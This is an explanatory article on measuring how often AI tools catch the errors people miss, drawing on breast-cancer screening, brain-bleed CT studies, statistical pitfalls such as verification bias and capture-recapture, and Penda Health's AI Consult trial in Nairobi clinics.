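*How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154 cancers the AI missed, so most of the AI's misses were not shared. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, radiologists would have missed only about 10 to 20% of those 154, which is the share of breast cancers that Hollingworth and colleagues estimate radiologists miss in general. The comparison is rough because that estimate comes from other patients.

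The study started with the cancers the AI missed, but a radiologist who uses the software needs to know how often it catches the ones she misses. About 51 of the 1,097 cancers went undetected by both the AI and the radiologists. If radiologists missed 10% of all the cancers, the AI flagged just over half of those. If they missed 20%, it flagged about three-quarters.

Two studies of how often AI finds what people missed give very different figures. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2020) examined chest X-rays with 65 nodules or masses, 8 of which the original radiologists had missed. The AI found 7 of those 8, though with so few misses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. The other study examined interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, usually because the patient has symptoms. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers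 Missed at Screening* (2025) reports that an AI marked about a third of them on the original screening images. Some interval cancers grow only after the screening, so the AI may have found a higher share of those that were visible.

RSNA's *AI Catches One Third of Interval Breast Cancers* (2025) reports that the interval cancers the AI marked tended to be larger and were more likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. In one case, the AI marked an area of architectural distortion, a sign that AI often misses, on the screening images of a 41-year-old woman. A radiologist had read those images as normal ten months before she found a lump.

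### A model of shared evidence

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how much a person can gain from an AI that has some of the same evidence she does. The model covers yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, and in its basic form both answers are equally likely beforehand.

The evidence in each case consists of cues, which are small, noisy hints towards yes or no. The person has some of the cues, and so does the AI. Each adds up its own cues into a score, which is positive if they favour yes and negative if they favour no. (The score is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the cues would be if the answer were yes.)

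Capability (τ) is the number of cues the person or AI has times how informative each cue is. Someone who relies on a single score is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. With a capability of 1, that probability is 76.0%.

Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A more powerful AI doesn't necessarily have less overlap. Suppose a case offers 100 cues and the person has 30 of them. An AI that picks up 10 cues at random will share 3 with the person on average, and one that picks up 50 will share 15, so the overlap is 30% either way. Kong and colleagues conclude that developers should train AI to supply the cues people lack, because making it more capable may not reduce the overlap.

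The person then combines the two scores, weighting each. She may mistakenly treat the AI's evidence as entirely new when she already has part of it, which Kong and colleagues call correlation neglect. She can also give the AI's score too much or too little weight in general. They call this general weight trust, but it describes what she does with the AI's output, so it is closer to what Lee and See call reliance.

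Suppose she and the AI both have a capability of 1, so each alone is right 76.0% of the time. She does best by weighting the two scores equally, which makes her right with probability Φ(1/√(1 + λ)).

| Overlap | Best accuracy together | Share of her errors on which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 76% |
| Half | 79.3% | 53% |
| Full | 76.0% | 0% |

The last column also follows from the model. It is similar to the conditional catch rate but counts her false alarms as well as her misses. At half overlap, the AI is right on 53% of the cases she would get wrong, but her accuracy rises by only 3.3 points because the AI is wrong on just as many cases that she would get right. The two disagree about a quarter of the time, and siding with the stronger score is correct in only 63% of those disagreements. She could reach 80.7% accuracy if the AI showed her its separate cues, because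 she could then count each shared cue only once.

### How a stronger AI can do harm

In this example, double-counting makes her too confident but doesn't make her less accurate, because equal weights happen to be best. It does reduce her accuracy when the AI is weaker than she is and she already has most of its evidence.

Suppose a person has 100 cues, 90% of the AI's cues are among them, and she adds the AI's score to hers at full weight. She then counts every shared cue twice. An AI with 10 cues gives her 1 new cue and makes her count 9 twice. An AI with 30 cues gives her 3 new ones but makes her count 27 twice, so her decision leans too heavily on about a quarter of her evidence and any noise in it. With an AI that has 80 cues, she counts 72 of her own twice. Her evidence is weighted more evenly because most of it is now doubled, and the 8 new cues are enough to make up for the remaining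 imbalance.

| AI's capability (hers is 1) | AI alone | Together, double-counting | Together, with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | 65.1% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| 0.8 | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

Raising the AI's capability from 0.1 to 0.3 makes her slightly less accurate, although the AI improves by more than six points. With the AI at 0.3, she should give a weight of about 0.13 to its score and 0.96 to her own. But the loss is small. At this overlap, it never exceeds one point if she weights the two scores equally, and it reaches about 2.7 points if she gives the AI's score twice the weight of her own.

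Kong and colleagues divide the possibilities into three regions: impairment, where the person does best alone; complementarity, where the person and the AI do best together; and automation, where the AI does best alone. At 90% overlap, a person who double-counts at full weight does best alone until the AI's capability reaches 0.8. Working together is then best up to about 1.07, and above that the AI does best alone. At 50% overlap, the AI never makes the person do worse than they would alone, and working together is best until the AI's capability reaches 1.62.

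Giving the AI less weight can help when the AI is weak but hurt when it is strong. If a person halves the weight, an AI with 90% overlap reduces their accuracy only when its capability is below 0.6, instead of below 0.8. But at 50% overlap, the AI alone starts to outperform the pair at a capability of 1.41 instead of 1.62. With the best weights, the pair is never less accurate than either the person or the AI alone, so any loss of accuracy comes only from how the person combines the evidence.

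In the model, shared errors come from shared cues, which leaves out at least one other cause. Dense tissue can hide a tumour from both the person and the AI, and then no choice of weights will help because neither has the evidence.

### A test with real workers

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers got help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both far weaker than current models. They analysed answers from 315 workers who had recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, which gave 2,199 pairs of answers, one without help and one with it.

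The workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with the AI, even though they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the optimal weight. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. With Llama they reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The "quarter" may understate how good the workers' reasons for caution were. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence on each question by how often the AI was right in up to 50 attempts, but a worker saw only one response and couldn't know whether the AI would have given the same answer every time.

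Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's whenever they disagreed, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The researchers think this is because workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

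The experiment provides little evidence about harm from double-counting, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the weight these workers gave the AI, the model predicts impairment only when overlap exceeds about 86%. Overlap varied by subject, from about 20% in maths to almost none in moral reasoning. It could be much higher for a radiologist and an AI that study the same image, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

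### When teams did better in experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second comparison sets a high standard, and taking the higher of two noisy scores raises it slightly. A hospital that can't let software read scans unsupervised may care more about the comparison with people alone.

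Results varied widely around the average. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Results also depended on the kind of task. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could not be distinguished from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

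Kong and colleagues' model predicts that combinations will do worse than strong AI alone if people give the AI too little weight. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. The Llama result fits this idea fairly well, since the workers did better than a rule that couldn't read the AI's answers. Both explanations could be true. Combinations did worst on tasks where AI did better than people alone, and there are probably many more of these tasks now because AI has become much stronger since June 2023.

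These experiments are only a partial guide to flagging. In more than 95% of the AI-assisted systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and the AI had usually given a complete answer. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few results, the gain could be due to chance.

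An AI can help catch a person's errors even when it is less accurate than the person overall. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people classified pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 90% of the time. If that gain came from following the AI, people must have accepted its correct answer on roughly nine of every 19 pictures they would otherwise have got wrong. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI was again right 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, because people overruled the AI too often when it was right.

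## How can we measure whether an AI catches what people miss?

To calculate an AI's conditional catch rate, researchers need to know what people concluded on their own, what the AI flagged on the same items, and which items actually contained a problem. Hospitals already record their radiologists' conclusions, and running software on old scans is easy. Establishing which scans actually contained a problem is much harder, and the method researchers use can determine the catch rate before the AI examines any scans.

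### Who found which bleeds

The Stockholm study of 3,902 head scans comes closer than most studies to what is needed. An on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, read each scan first, and a board-certified radiologist read it again within a few days. Järlevi and colleagues call them reader 1 and reader 2, though 49 people did the first readings and 30 did the second. The hospital didn't use any of the three AI products at the time, so their flags couldn't have influenced either reader.

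The study counted 176 scans with a bleed. Reader 1 had missed 24 of them and reader 2 had missed 8. The published totals for each reader, each product and each pairing are enough to calculate who found what:

| Scans with a bleed | Reader 1 and AI-C | Reader 1 and AI-B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 142 | 109 |
| Found by the reader only | 10 | 43 |
| Found by the AI only | 17 | 3 |
| Found by neither | 7 | 21 |
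| Total | 176 | 176 |

AI-C, made by Aidoc, caught 17 of the 24 bleeds that reader 1 missed (71%). AI-B, whose maker asked to stay anonymous, caught 3 (13%). Both products did better across all 176 bleeds, where AI-C caught 90.3% and AI-B caught 63.6%. If their misses had been unrelated to reader 1's, AI-C would have caught about 22 of the 24 and AI-B about 15. The bleeds that people missed were mostly very small, shallow ones over the upper surface of the brain.

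These calculations can't include the third product, AI-A, because the study's tables are inconsistent about how many of reader 1's misses it caught. One table gives 3, and another implies 6.

With only 24 misses, chance could have affected these results considerably. The exact 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from 49% to 87% for AI-C and from 3% to 32% for AI-B. We can be fairly sure that AI-C catches more of reader 1's misses than AI-B does, but we can't tell whether it catches half of them or nearly nine-tenths.

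AI-C also raised false flags on 39 scans, and AI-B on 94. A reader who reopened every flagged scan she had passed as clean would recheck at most 39 clean scans to recover 17 bleeds with AI-C, and at most 94 to recover 3 with AI-B.

Järlevi and colleagues calculate that reader 1 and AI-C together would detect 96.0% of bleeds. They describe this as an upper bound because it assumes that the reader accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one.

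The scoring rule also affects these numbers. The 176 scans contained 256 separate findings, but a reader or product got full credit for a scan by detecting any one finding on it. If a reader reported one bleed and overlooked another on the same scan, the second bleed didn't count as a miss, and an AI that flagged it got no credit for a catch. People are prone to such misses because of satisfaction of search, the tendency to overlook further abnormalities after finding one.

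### Bleeds that only an AI could bring to light

Järlevi and colleagues reviewed only the scans that a radiologist or an AI had marked as suspicious, so a bleed that both radiologists missed could be counted only if an AI flagged it. All eight of reader 2's misses were counted this way.

If the study had tested only AI-C, which flagged six of those eight bleeds, nobody would have known about the other two. The study would have found that reader 2 missed six bleeds and that AI-C caught all six. If it had tested only AI-B, it would have found that reader 2 missed three bleeds and that AI-B caught all three. Any product tested alone would have scored 100% if it flagged at least one bleed that reader 2 missed. Testing three products together lets each reveal some of the others' failures, but not all of them.

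A Berlin study shows why reviewing only the cases where an AI and a person disagree can't reveal what share of the person's misses the AI catches. Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, ran Aidoc's software on 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. Neuroradiologists then reviewed the 162 scans on which the software and the original report disagreed. They confirmed 33 bleeds that appeared only in the report and 29 that only the software had flagged. Of those 29, 25 were on scans done outside regular working hours. Nobody looked for bleeds that both had missed, so the software had caught every known miss in the reports, and the study can't establish how many more there were. Kundisch and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't calculate diagnostic accuracy from this design.

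If one in 500 of the 3,517 unreviewed Stockholm scans contained a bleed, reader 1 would have missed 7 more, and AI-C's catch rate would fall from 71% to 55%. If one in 100 did, it would fall to 29%. Järlevi and colleagues think it unlikely that many significant bleeds were missed, and one in 100 seems too high after two radiologists have looked. But even one in 500 would lower AI-C's catch rate substantially, while barely changing its specificity.

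The 16 bleeds that reader 1 missed and reader 2 found avoid this problem, because a person discovered them without the AI. AI-C caught 11 of them, or 69% (exact interval 41% to 89%), and AI-B caught none (0% to 21%), as calculated from the published counts. So AI-C's result holds up reasonably well, while all three of AI-B's catches were bleeds that the researchers knew about only because an AI had flagged them. But this smaller group contains only bleeds that a second radiologist could see, so it doesn't show how well AI-C detects those that radiologists in general overlook.

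### Checking a sample of the unflagged items

Researchers can avoid the circularity by also checking a random sample of the unflagged items. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is necessary. Verification bias occurs when a test's result influences who receives the definitive check. A common correction applies the disease rate among checked people to unchecked people with the same test result.

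Day and colleagues used data from a prostate-cancer study in which 403 men had complete results from an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. Doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had marked something on his MRI. Applied to that group alone, the correction would extend his result to the other 220, implying that either all of them had cancer or none did. In Stockholm, the correction would have no data to use.

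Checking a few dozen negative results isn't enough either. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. An imaging test is abnormal in 100 of them. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of these turn out to have cancer. The test is normal in the other 400. Of those, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of these turn out to have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the test seems to have detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But 5 cancers in 40 normal results implies about 50 in all 400, and after correcting for the patients who had no biopsy, the test's sensitivity is only 57%.

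The correction depends too heavily on those 5 patients. With 2 cancers among the 40, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with 1 it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers point out that no sound method should produce such different results because of one patient in 500.

The same arithmetic shows how large a random check in Stockholm would need to be. If a specialist reviewed 500 of the 3,517 scans and found no bleeds, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, using a one-sided 95% limit. The remaining scans could then contain 18 bleeds, and AI-C's catch rate could be as low as 40%. If she reviewed 2,000 scans and found none, the lower limit on the catch rate would rise to 65%. Neither lower limit accounts for chance variation in the 17 catches.

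Randomly checking the records a filter rejected works much better when more of them are relevant. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, used a search to collect papers and then sampled 9,815 of the 132,899 records the search had rejected. From that sample, it estimated that the search had missed about 4,761 relevant papers and found only about 60% of all relevant papers. Nearly 4% of the rejected records were relevant, so the sample contained hundreds of relevant papers. If the rate had been one in 500, the sample would have contained about 20. The audit used AI to judge the sampled records, so the estimate would still leave out relevant papers that this AI couldn't recognise.

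When problems are very rare, the reviewer's false alarms can also inflate the measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the formula for online content labelled by a language model. The measured rate is *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ), where θ is the true rate, *r* is the share of real violations the labeller recognises and *f* is the share of harmless items it labels as violations. Suppose 0.2% of unflagged scans hide a bleed, and a reviewer recognises 90% of them but also reports a bleed on 0.5% of clean scans. She will report bleeds on 0.68% of the scans, more than three times the true rate. A study of unflagged items therefore needs a further check on whatever the reviewer finds.

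### Why capture–recapture gives too low a number

Capture–recapture is a tempting way to estimate shared misses without checking more scans. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make another catch. If a tenth of the fish in the later catch are marked, the first catch probably took about a tenth of the fish in the lake. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies the method to two lists of deaths. It estimates the total by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of people who appear on both.

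According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues also used the method to estimate how many defects remained after a software inspection, treating each inspector's finds as one catch. They applied it to 13 review sessions but could not check their estimates, because nobody knew the true number of defects.

The Stockholm data allow a partial test, since we know of at least 176 bleeds. Reader 1 found 152, AI-C found 159, and they had 142 in common. The estimate is 152 × 159 / 142, or 170, which is lower than the known number. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples and gives a confidence interval. For reader 1 and AI-C, the interval is 168 to 173, which still excludes 176. With AI-B in place of AI-C, the estimate is 156.

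The error looks worse when we count only the bleeds that both the reader and the AI missed. Reader 1 and AI-C found 169 bleeds between them, and the formula implies that both missed about one other, but they both missed at least 7. For reader 1 and AI-B, the formula also implies about one shared miss, but there were at least 21.

The formula fails because it assumes the two searches are independent. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that the estimate is too low when a case found by one source is more likely to be found by the other. It also quotes a warning that nobody can test the assumption directly. With only two sources, we can't tell from the overlap alone whether they are independent.

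The assumption fails if the same bleeds are hard for both the radiologist and the AI, even if their misses are otherwise unrelated. In a hypothetical set of 100 obvious bleeds and 20 faint ones, a radiologist and an AI each find 99% of the obvious bleeds and 20% of the faint ones, and their misses are unrelated among bleeds of the same kind. Each finds 103 of the 120, a sensitivity of 86%. But 16 of the radiologist's 17 misses are faint, so the AI catches only about 4 of the 17, or 25%. They find about 99 bleeds in common, so the capture–recapture estimate of the total is 107 instead of 120.

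A more basic objection to using the method here is that it assumes the very thing we wanted to measure, which is how many of a reader's misses an AI catches. It assumes that the AI finds the same share of the bleeds she missed as of the bleeds she found. AI-C found 142 of the 152 bleeds that reader 1 found, or 93%, so the method assumes that it also caught 93% of those she missed. The estimate can still serve as a rough minimum where shared blind spots are likely, because if it already points to many undiscovered problems, there are probably more.

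### Using a second reader

A better source of truth is another person who examines every item without seeing the AI's output. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Geneva in which neither the trainees nor the senior radiologists could see the results of Aidoc's software. The senior radiologist's final report on each of 2,153 scans was the reference standard.

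By that standard there were 331 bleeds, of which the software detected 84.0% and the trainees 96.4%. The software caught 6 of the 12 bleeds the trainees missed (50%, exact confidence interval 21% to 79%). The 6 bleeds that both missed are counted because a senior radiologist reported them, regardless of the software's result. Adding the 16 Stockholm misses that reader 2 found brings the total to 17 caught out of 28, or 61%. This is only a rough average because the hospitals, and possibly the software versions, differed, but it is well below the software's sensitivity in either city.

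In Geneva, the software flagged no bleed that the senior radiologist had missed. It might therefore have helped the trainees, but it would have added nothing to the final reports. A catch rate depends on both the AI and the people using it, so a hospital can't assume that a rate measured on trainees will hold for its specialists.

The second reader should also be independent of the first. In Geneva, senior radiologists verified the trainees' reports, so a trainee's conclusion may have influenced them. Something similar probably happened in Stockholm, where reader 2 never missed a bleed that reader 1 had found. If their misses had been unrelated, we would expect about seven such misses.

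*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes 99,013 mammography screening examinations, each read by two radiologists who didn't know each other's conclusions. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82. Those 82 cancers would make a good test for an AI, since people found them without its help. The second reading also increased the number of women recalled unnecessarily from 2,312 to 2,842.

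An expert who sees the AI's output is a much weaker reference. In Moscow, Khoruzhaya and colleagues reported "complete complementarity" because AI had identified all 12 of the radiologists' misses and radiologists had reported all 45 bleeds that AI missed. Two experts reviewed every scan and could in principle have found bleeds that both the radiologist and AI had missed, but they had access to the radiologist's report and the AI's result. An expert who knows that neither found a bleed may not search as hard.

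Even if the experts missed nothing, the result is less remarkable than it sounds, because the AI detected 95.9% of all bleeds. If its misses were unrelated to the radiologists', it would still have caught all 12 of the bleeds they missed about 61% of the time. Khoruzhaya and colleagues calculate that the AI could miss as many as 26.5% of the bleeds that radiologists miss. The radiologists also failed to report these 12 bleeds despite a flag, so the sample doesn't include the misses of radiologists working alone.

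### How many misses a study needs

Khoruzhaya and colleagues chose their sample size with a standard formula, *n* = *Z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the expected rate, *d* is the margin of error, and *Z*² is 3.84 for 95% confidence. They expected a sensitivity of about 90% and wanted to measure it to within 2 percentage points, which required 864 scans with a bleed. They ended up with 1,101, which is plenty for estimating sensitivity, but radiologists missed the bleed in only 12 of them.

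To estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within 10 points, the same formula gives 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1², or 81 human misses. Reader 1 in Stockholm missed one bleed in every 163 scans, so a study would need some 13,000 scans at that rate, or about 52,000 for a margin of 5 points. Studies of better readers need more scans. Reader 2 had one known miss in every 488 scans, so finding 81 misses would take about 40,000. Someone also has to determine whether each scan shows a bleed without relying on the AI.

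The mammography study shows that this is feasible, since it had 82 misses, almost exactly the number required. A hospital with routine double reading can also collect misses over time. Second readers at the Stockholm hospital caught 16 in five months, and at that rate it would have 81 in a little over two years. It could then test any new product on only those scans to estimate its catch rate, and on a sample of ordinary scans to count its false flags.

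### Planting errors

Researchers who can't wait for enough real misses can plant problems in known places. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags while security officers are working, and records whether the officers notice. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require airports to use threat image projection, partly to identify officers who miss too much.

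A hospital could similarly insert bleeds into clean scans, note which ones its radiologists missed, and count how many of those the AI flagged. If people missed planted bleeds as often as reader 1 missed real ones, the hospital would need to plant about 600 to get the necessary 81 misses. It could also tell each radiologist immediately when the AI had failed to flag a planted bleed, feedback they almost never get in ordinary work.

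The accuracy of the measurement then depends on whether planted errors resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had security officers rate a representative sample of planted airport images, and the officers found flaws in about a quarter. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) had already planned to compare officers' performance on real and fictional threats. A study of AI would have to make that comparison for the software as well as for the people. Software might detect a faint edge, invisible to a radiologist, around a bleed pasted into a scan, which would make its measured catch rate far too high.

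The choice of errors to plant matters just as much. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent the real threats, and warns that viewing angle, overlapping objects and clutter in a bag affect difficulty. If a hospital copies bleeds from its own reports, it will plant only the kinds that somebody found, leaving out the hardest cases, where the AI is also likely to do worst. Planting errors also makes problems more common, and people miss a smaller share of problems when they are common.

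### Waiting to see, and what silence costs

Follow-up can sometimes show whether a finding was real, but it works poorly for small bleeds. Of the nine flagged bleeds that the Melbourne audit confirmed, Zia and colleagues found that two appeared in a separate report and three were expected after surgery. Follow-up could not settle the other four, because two patients had a later scan on which the blood had gone and two had no later scan.

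Waiting to see what was missed works better for cancer, because cancer usually grows. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, used 114,229 mammograms from San Francisco, all from women with at least 12 months of follow-up. Doctors diagnosed 864 cancers within a year. Radiologists had recalled the woman after the mammogram in 716 of these cases and missed the other 148.

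Follow-up also introduces bias. A woman whom the radiologist recalls is examined further at once, but a cancer in a woman who isn't recalled counts only if it is found within the year. A woman with a slow-growing cancer that the radiologist missed may therefore be recorded as cancer-free. Other cancers, including some found between screening rounds, may not have been visible on the original mammogram. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* warns that checking people with normal results less thoroughly can lead researchers to prefer the worse of two tests.

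Bernstein and colleagues simulated a form of triage in which an AI removes the mammograms it scores as low-risk, so radiologists never see them. The AI was Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year. The researchers measured the harm with two false omission rates. The gross rate is the share of removed mammograms that belong to women with cancer. The net rate counts only the cancers that radiologists had found in ordinary practice, since they would have missed the others anyway.

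| | Cut-off 0.20 | Cut-off 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms removed | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them (gross) | 223 (0.26%) | 49 (0.12%) |
| Of these, found by radiologists (net) | 141 (0.17%) | 30 (0.07%) |
| Radiologists' misses that the AI kept | 66 of 148 (45%) | 129 of 148 (87%) |

The gross rate describes how far someone can trust the AI when it flags nothing. The net rate describes what a clinic would lose by relying on the AI instead of its radiologists in those cases, so it also depends on how good the radiologists are. If they missed every cancer, the net rate would be zero, however bad the AI was.

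Bernstein and colleagues also calculate an adjusted rate, because radiologists with fewer mammograms to read might find some of the cancers they used to miss. If they found 30% of the 66 such cancers that the AI kept at the higher cut-off, the net loss would fall from 141 cancers to 121. At the lower cut-off, the same improvement would find about 39 more cancers, which exceeds the 30 lost. But the 30% is hypothetical, and at the higher cut-off the net loss would still be 75 cancers even if radiologists found all 66.

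The last row of the table shows the conditional catch rate, calculated from the published counts. At a cut-off of 0.20, Mirai kept 74% of all cancers but only 45% of those that radiologists had missed. A catch rate means little unless we also know how much the AI flags. At the lower cut-off, Mirai kept 87% of the missed cancers, but it also kept 64% of all the mammograms, and keeping 64% at random would have retained about 64% of the missed cancers.

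The information a flag gives the person who receives it also matters. At the higher cut-off, Mirai flagged 25,061 of the mammograms that radiologists had passed, and 66 of them, about one in 380, belonged to women with cancer. Mirai's score doesn't mark a suspicious spot, and a high score may reflect general risk more than anything visible in the image. A radiologist who went back to all 25,061 might recognise some of those cancers, but we can't tell from the simulation how many.

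## What do people do when the AI raises a flag?

A correct flag helps only if the recipient acts on it. Some of the most detailed evidence on how often this happens comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and often no specialist to consult. Since 2024, these clinicians have had AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check their notes for mistakes.

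### How AI Consult works

At first, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that the share of visits where they pressed it rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. Clinicians mostly asked for advice on difficult or unclear cases, and the researchers warn that overconfident ones may not ask at all. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to catch oversights, because clinicians who have overlooked something don't know to ask about it.

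In early 2025, Penda replaced the button with a checker that runs in the background of every visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each time a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A result appears in under three seconds on average. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can view or ignore. A red pop-up means a serious concern, which she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

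Penda added the green tick because clinicians without it kept waiting in case an alert was coming. The tick also lets them distinguish a check that found nothing from one that never ran.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example of a useful alert. A clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis, but a blood test in the same record showed anaemia, which the diagnosis didn't mention. The copilot, AI Consult, pointed this out, and the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

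### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, most of whom work at Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. (The paper's group sizes, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to only 39,579. OpenAI gives 20,859 for the group with the tool, which fits the total, so the paper's figure probably has two digits swapped.) A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month of getting used to it, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

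The study's figures imply that, by the panel's standards, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29% with AI Consult, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Agreement among the panel's doctors about what counted as an error was only modestly better than chance. They also saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

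Doctors found more errors in visits that ended with a more serious alert. The table shows how often they found each kind of error, by the colour of the final check. It includes visits where the clinician couldn't see the alerts, because the software still ran silently and recorded them.

| Type of error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
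| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Diagnostic errors were less common in visits with a green tick, but doctors still found one in about a fifth of those visits. The colour was almost no use for judging the clinician's choice of tests.

In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and started a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues offered coaching, and managers showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. Penda had also fixed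 slow and unreliable alerts during the first month, so the campaign may not explain all of the improvement.

The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. Among those with the tool, the share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a gain in skill, though some clinicians may simply have learned which omissions in their notes set off an alert.

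Penda's staff reported two deaths during the study, and the software had raised red alerts in both cases. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who had no access to the software, so the alerts stayed hidden. An infant with low oxygen levels saw a clinician who had access, but red alerts were not yet appearing reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers thought acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

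### A trial that followed the patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI Consult also improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

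Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted result leans towards a benefit but is compatible with no effect.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the proportion of patients treated with the tool varied widely between clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the US public broadcaster NPR, reports the adjusted figure, a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

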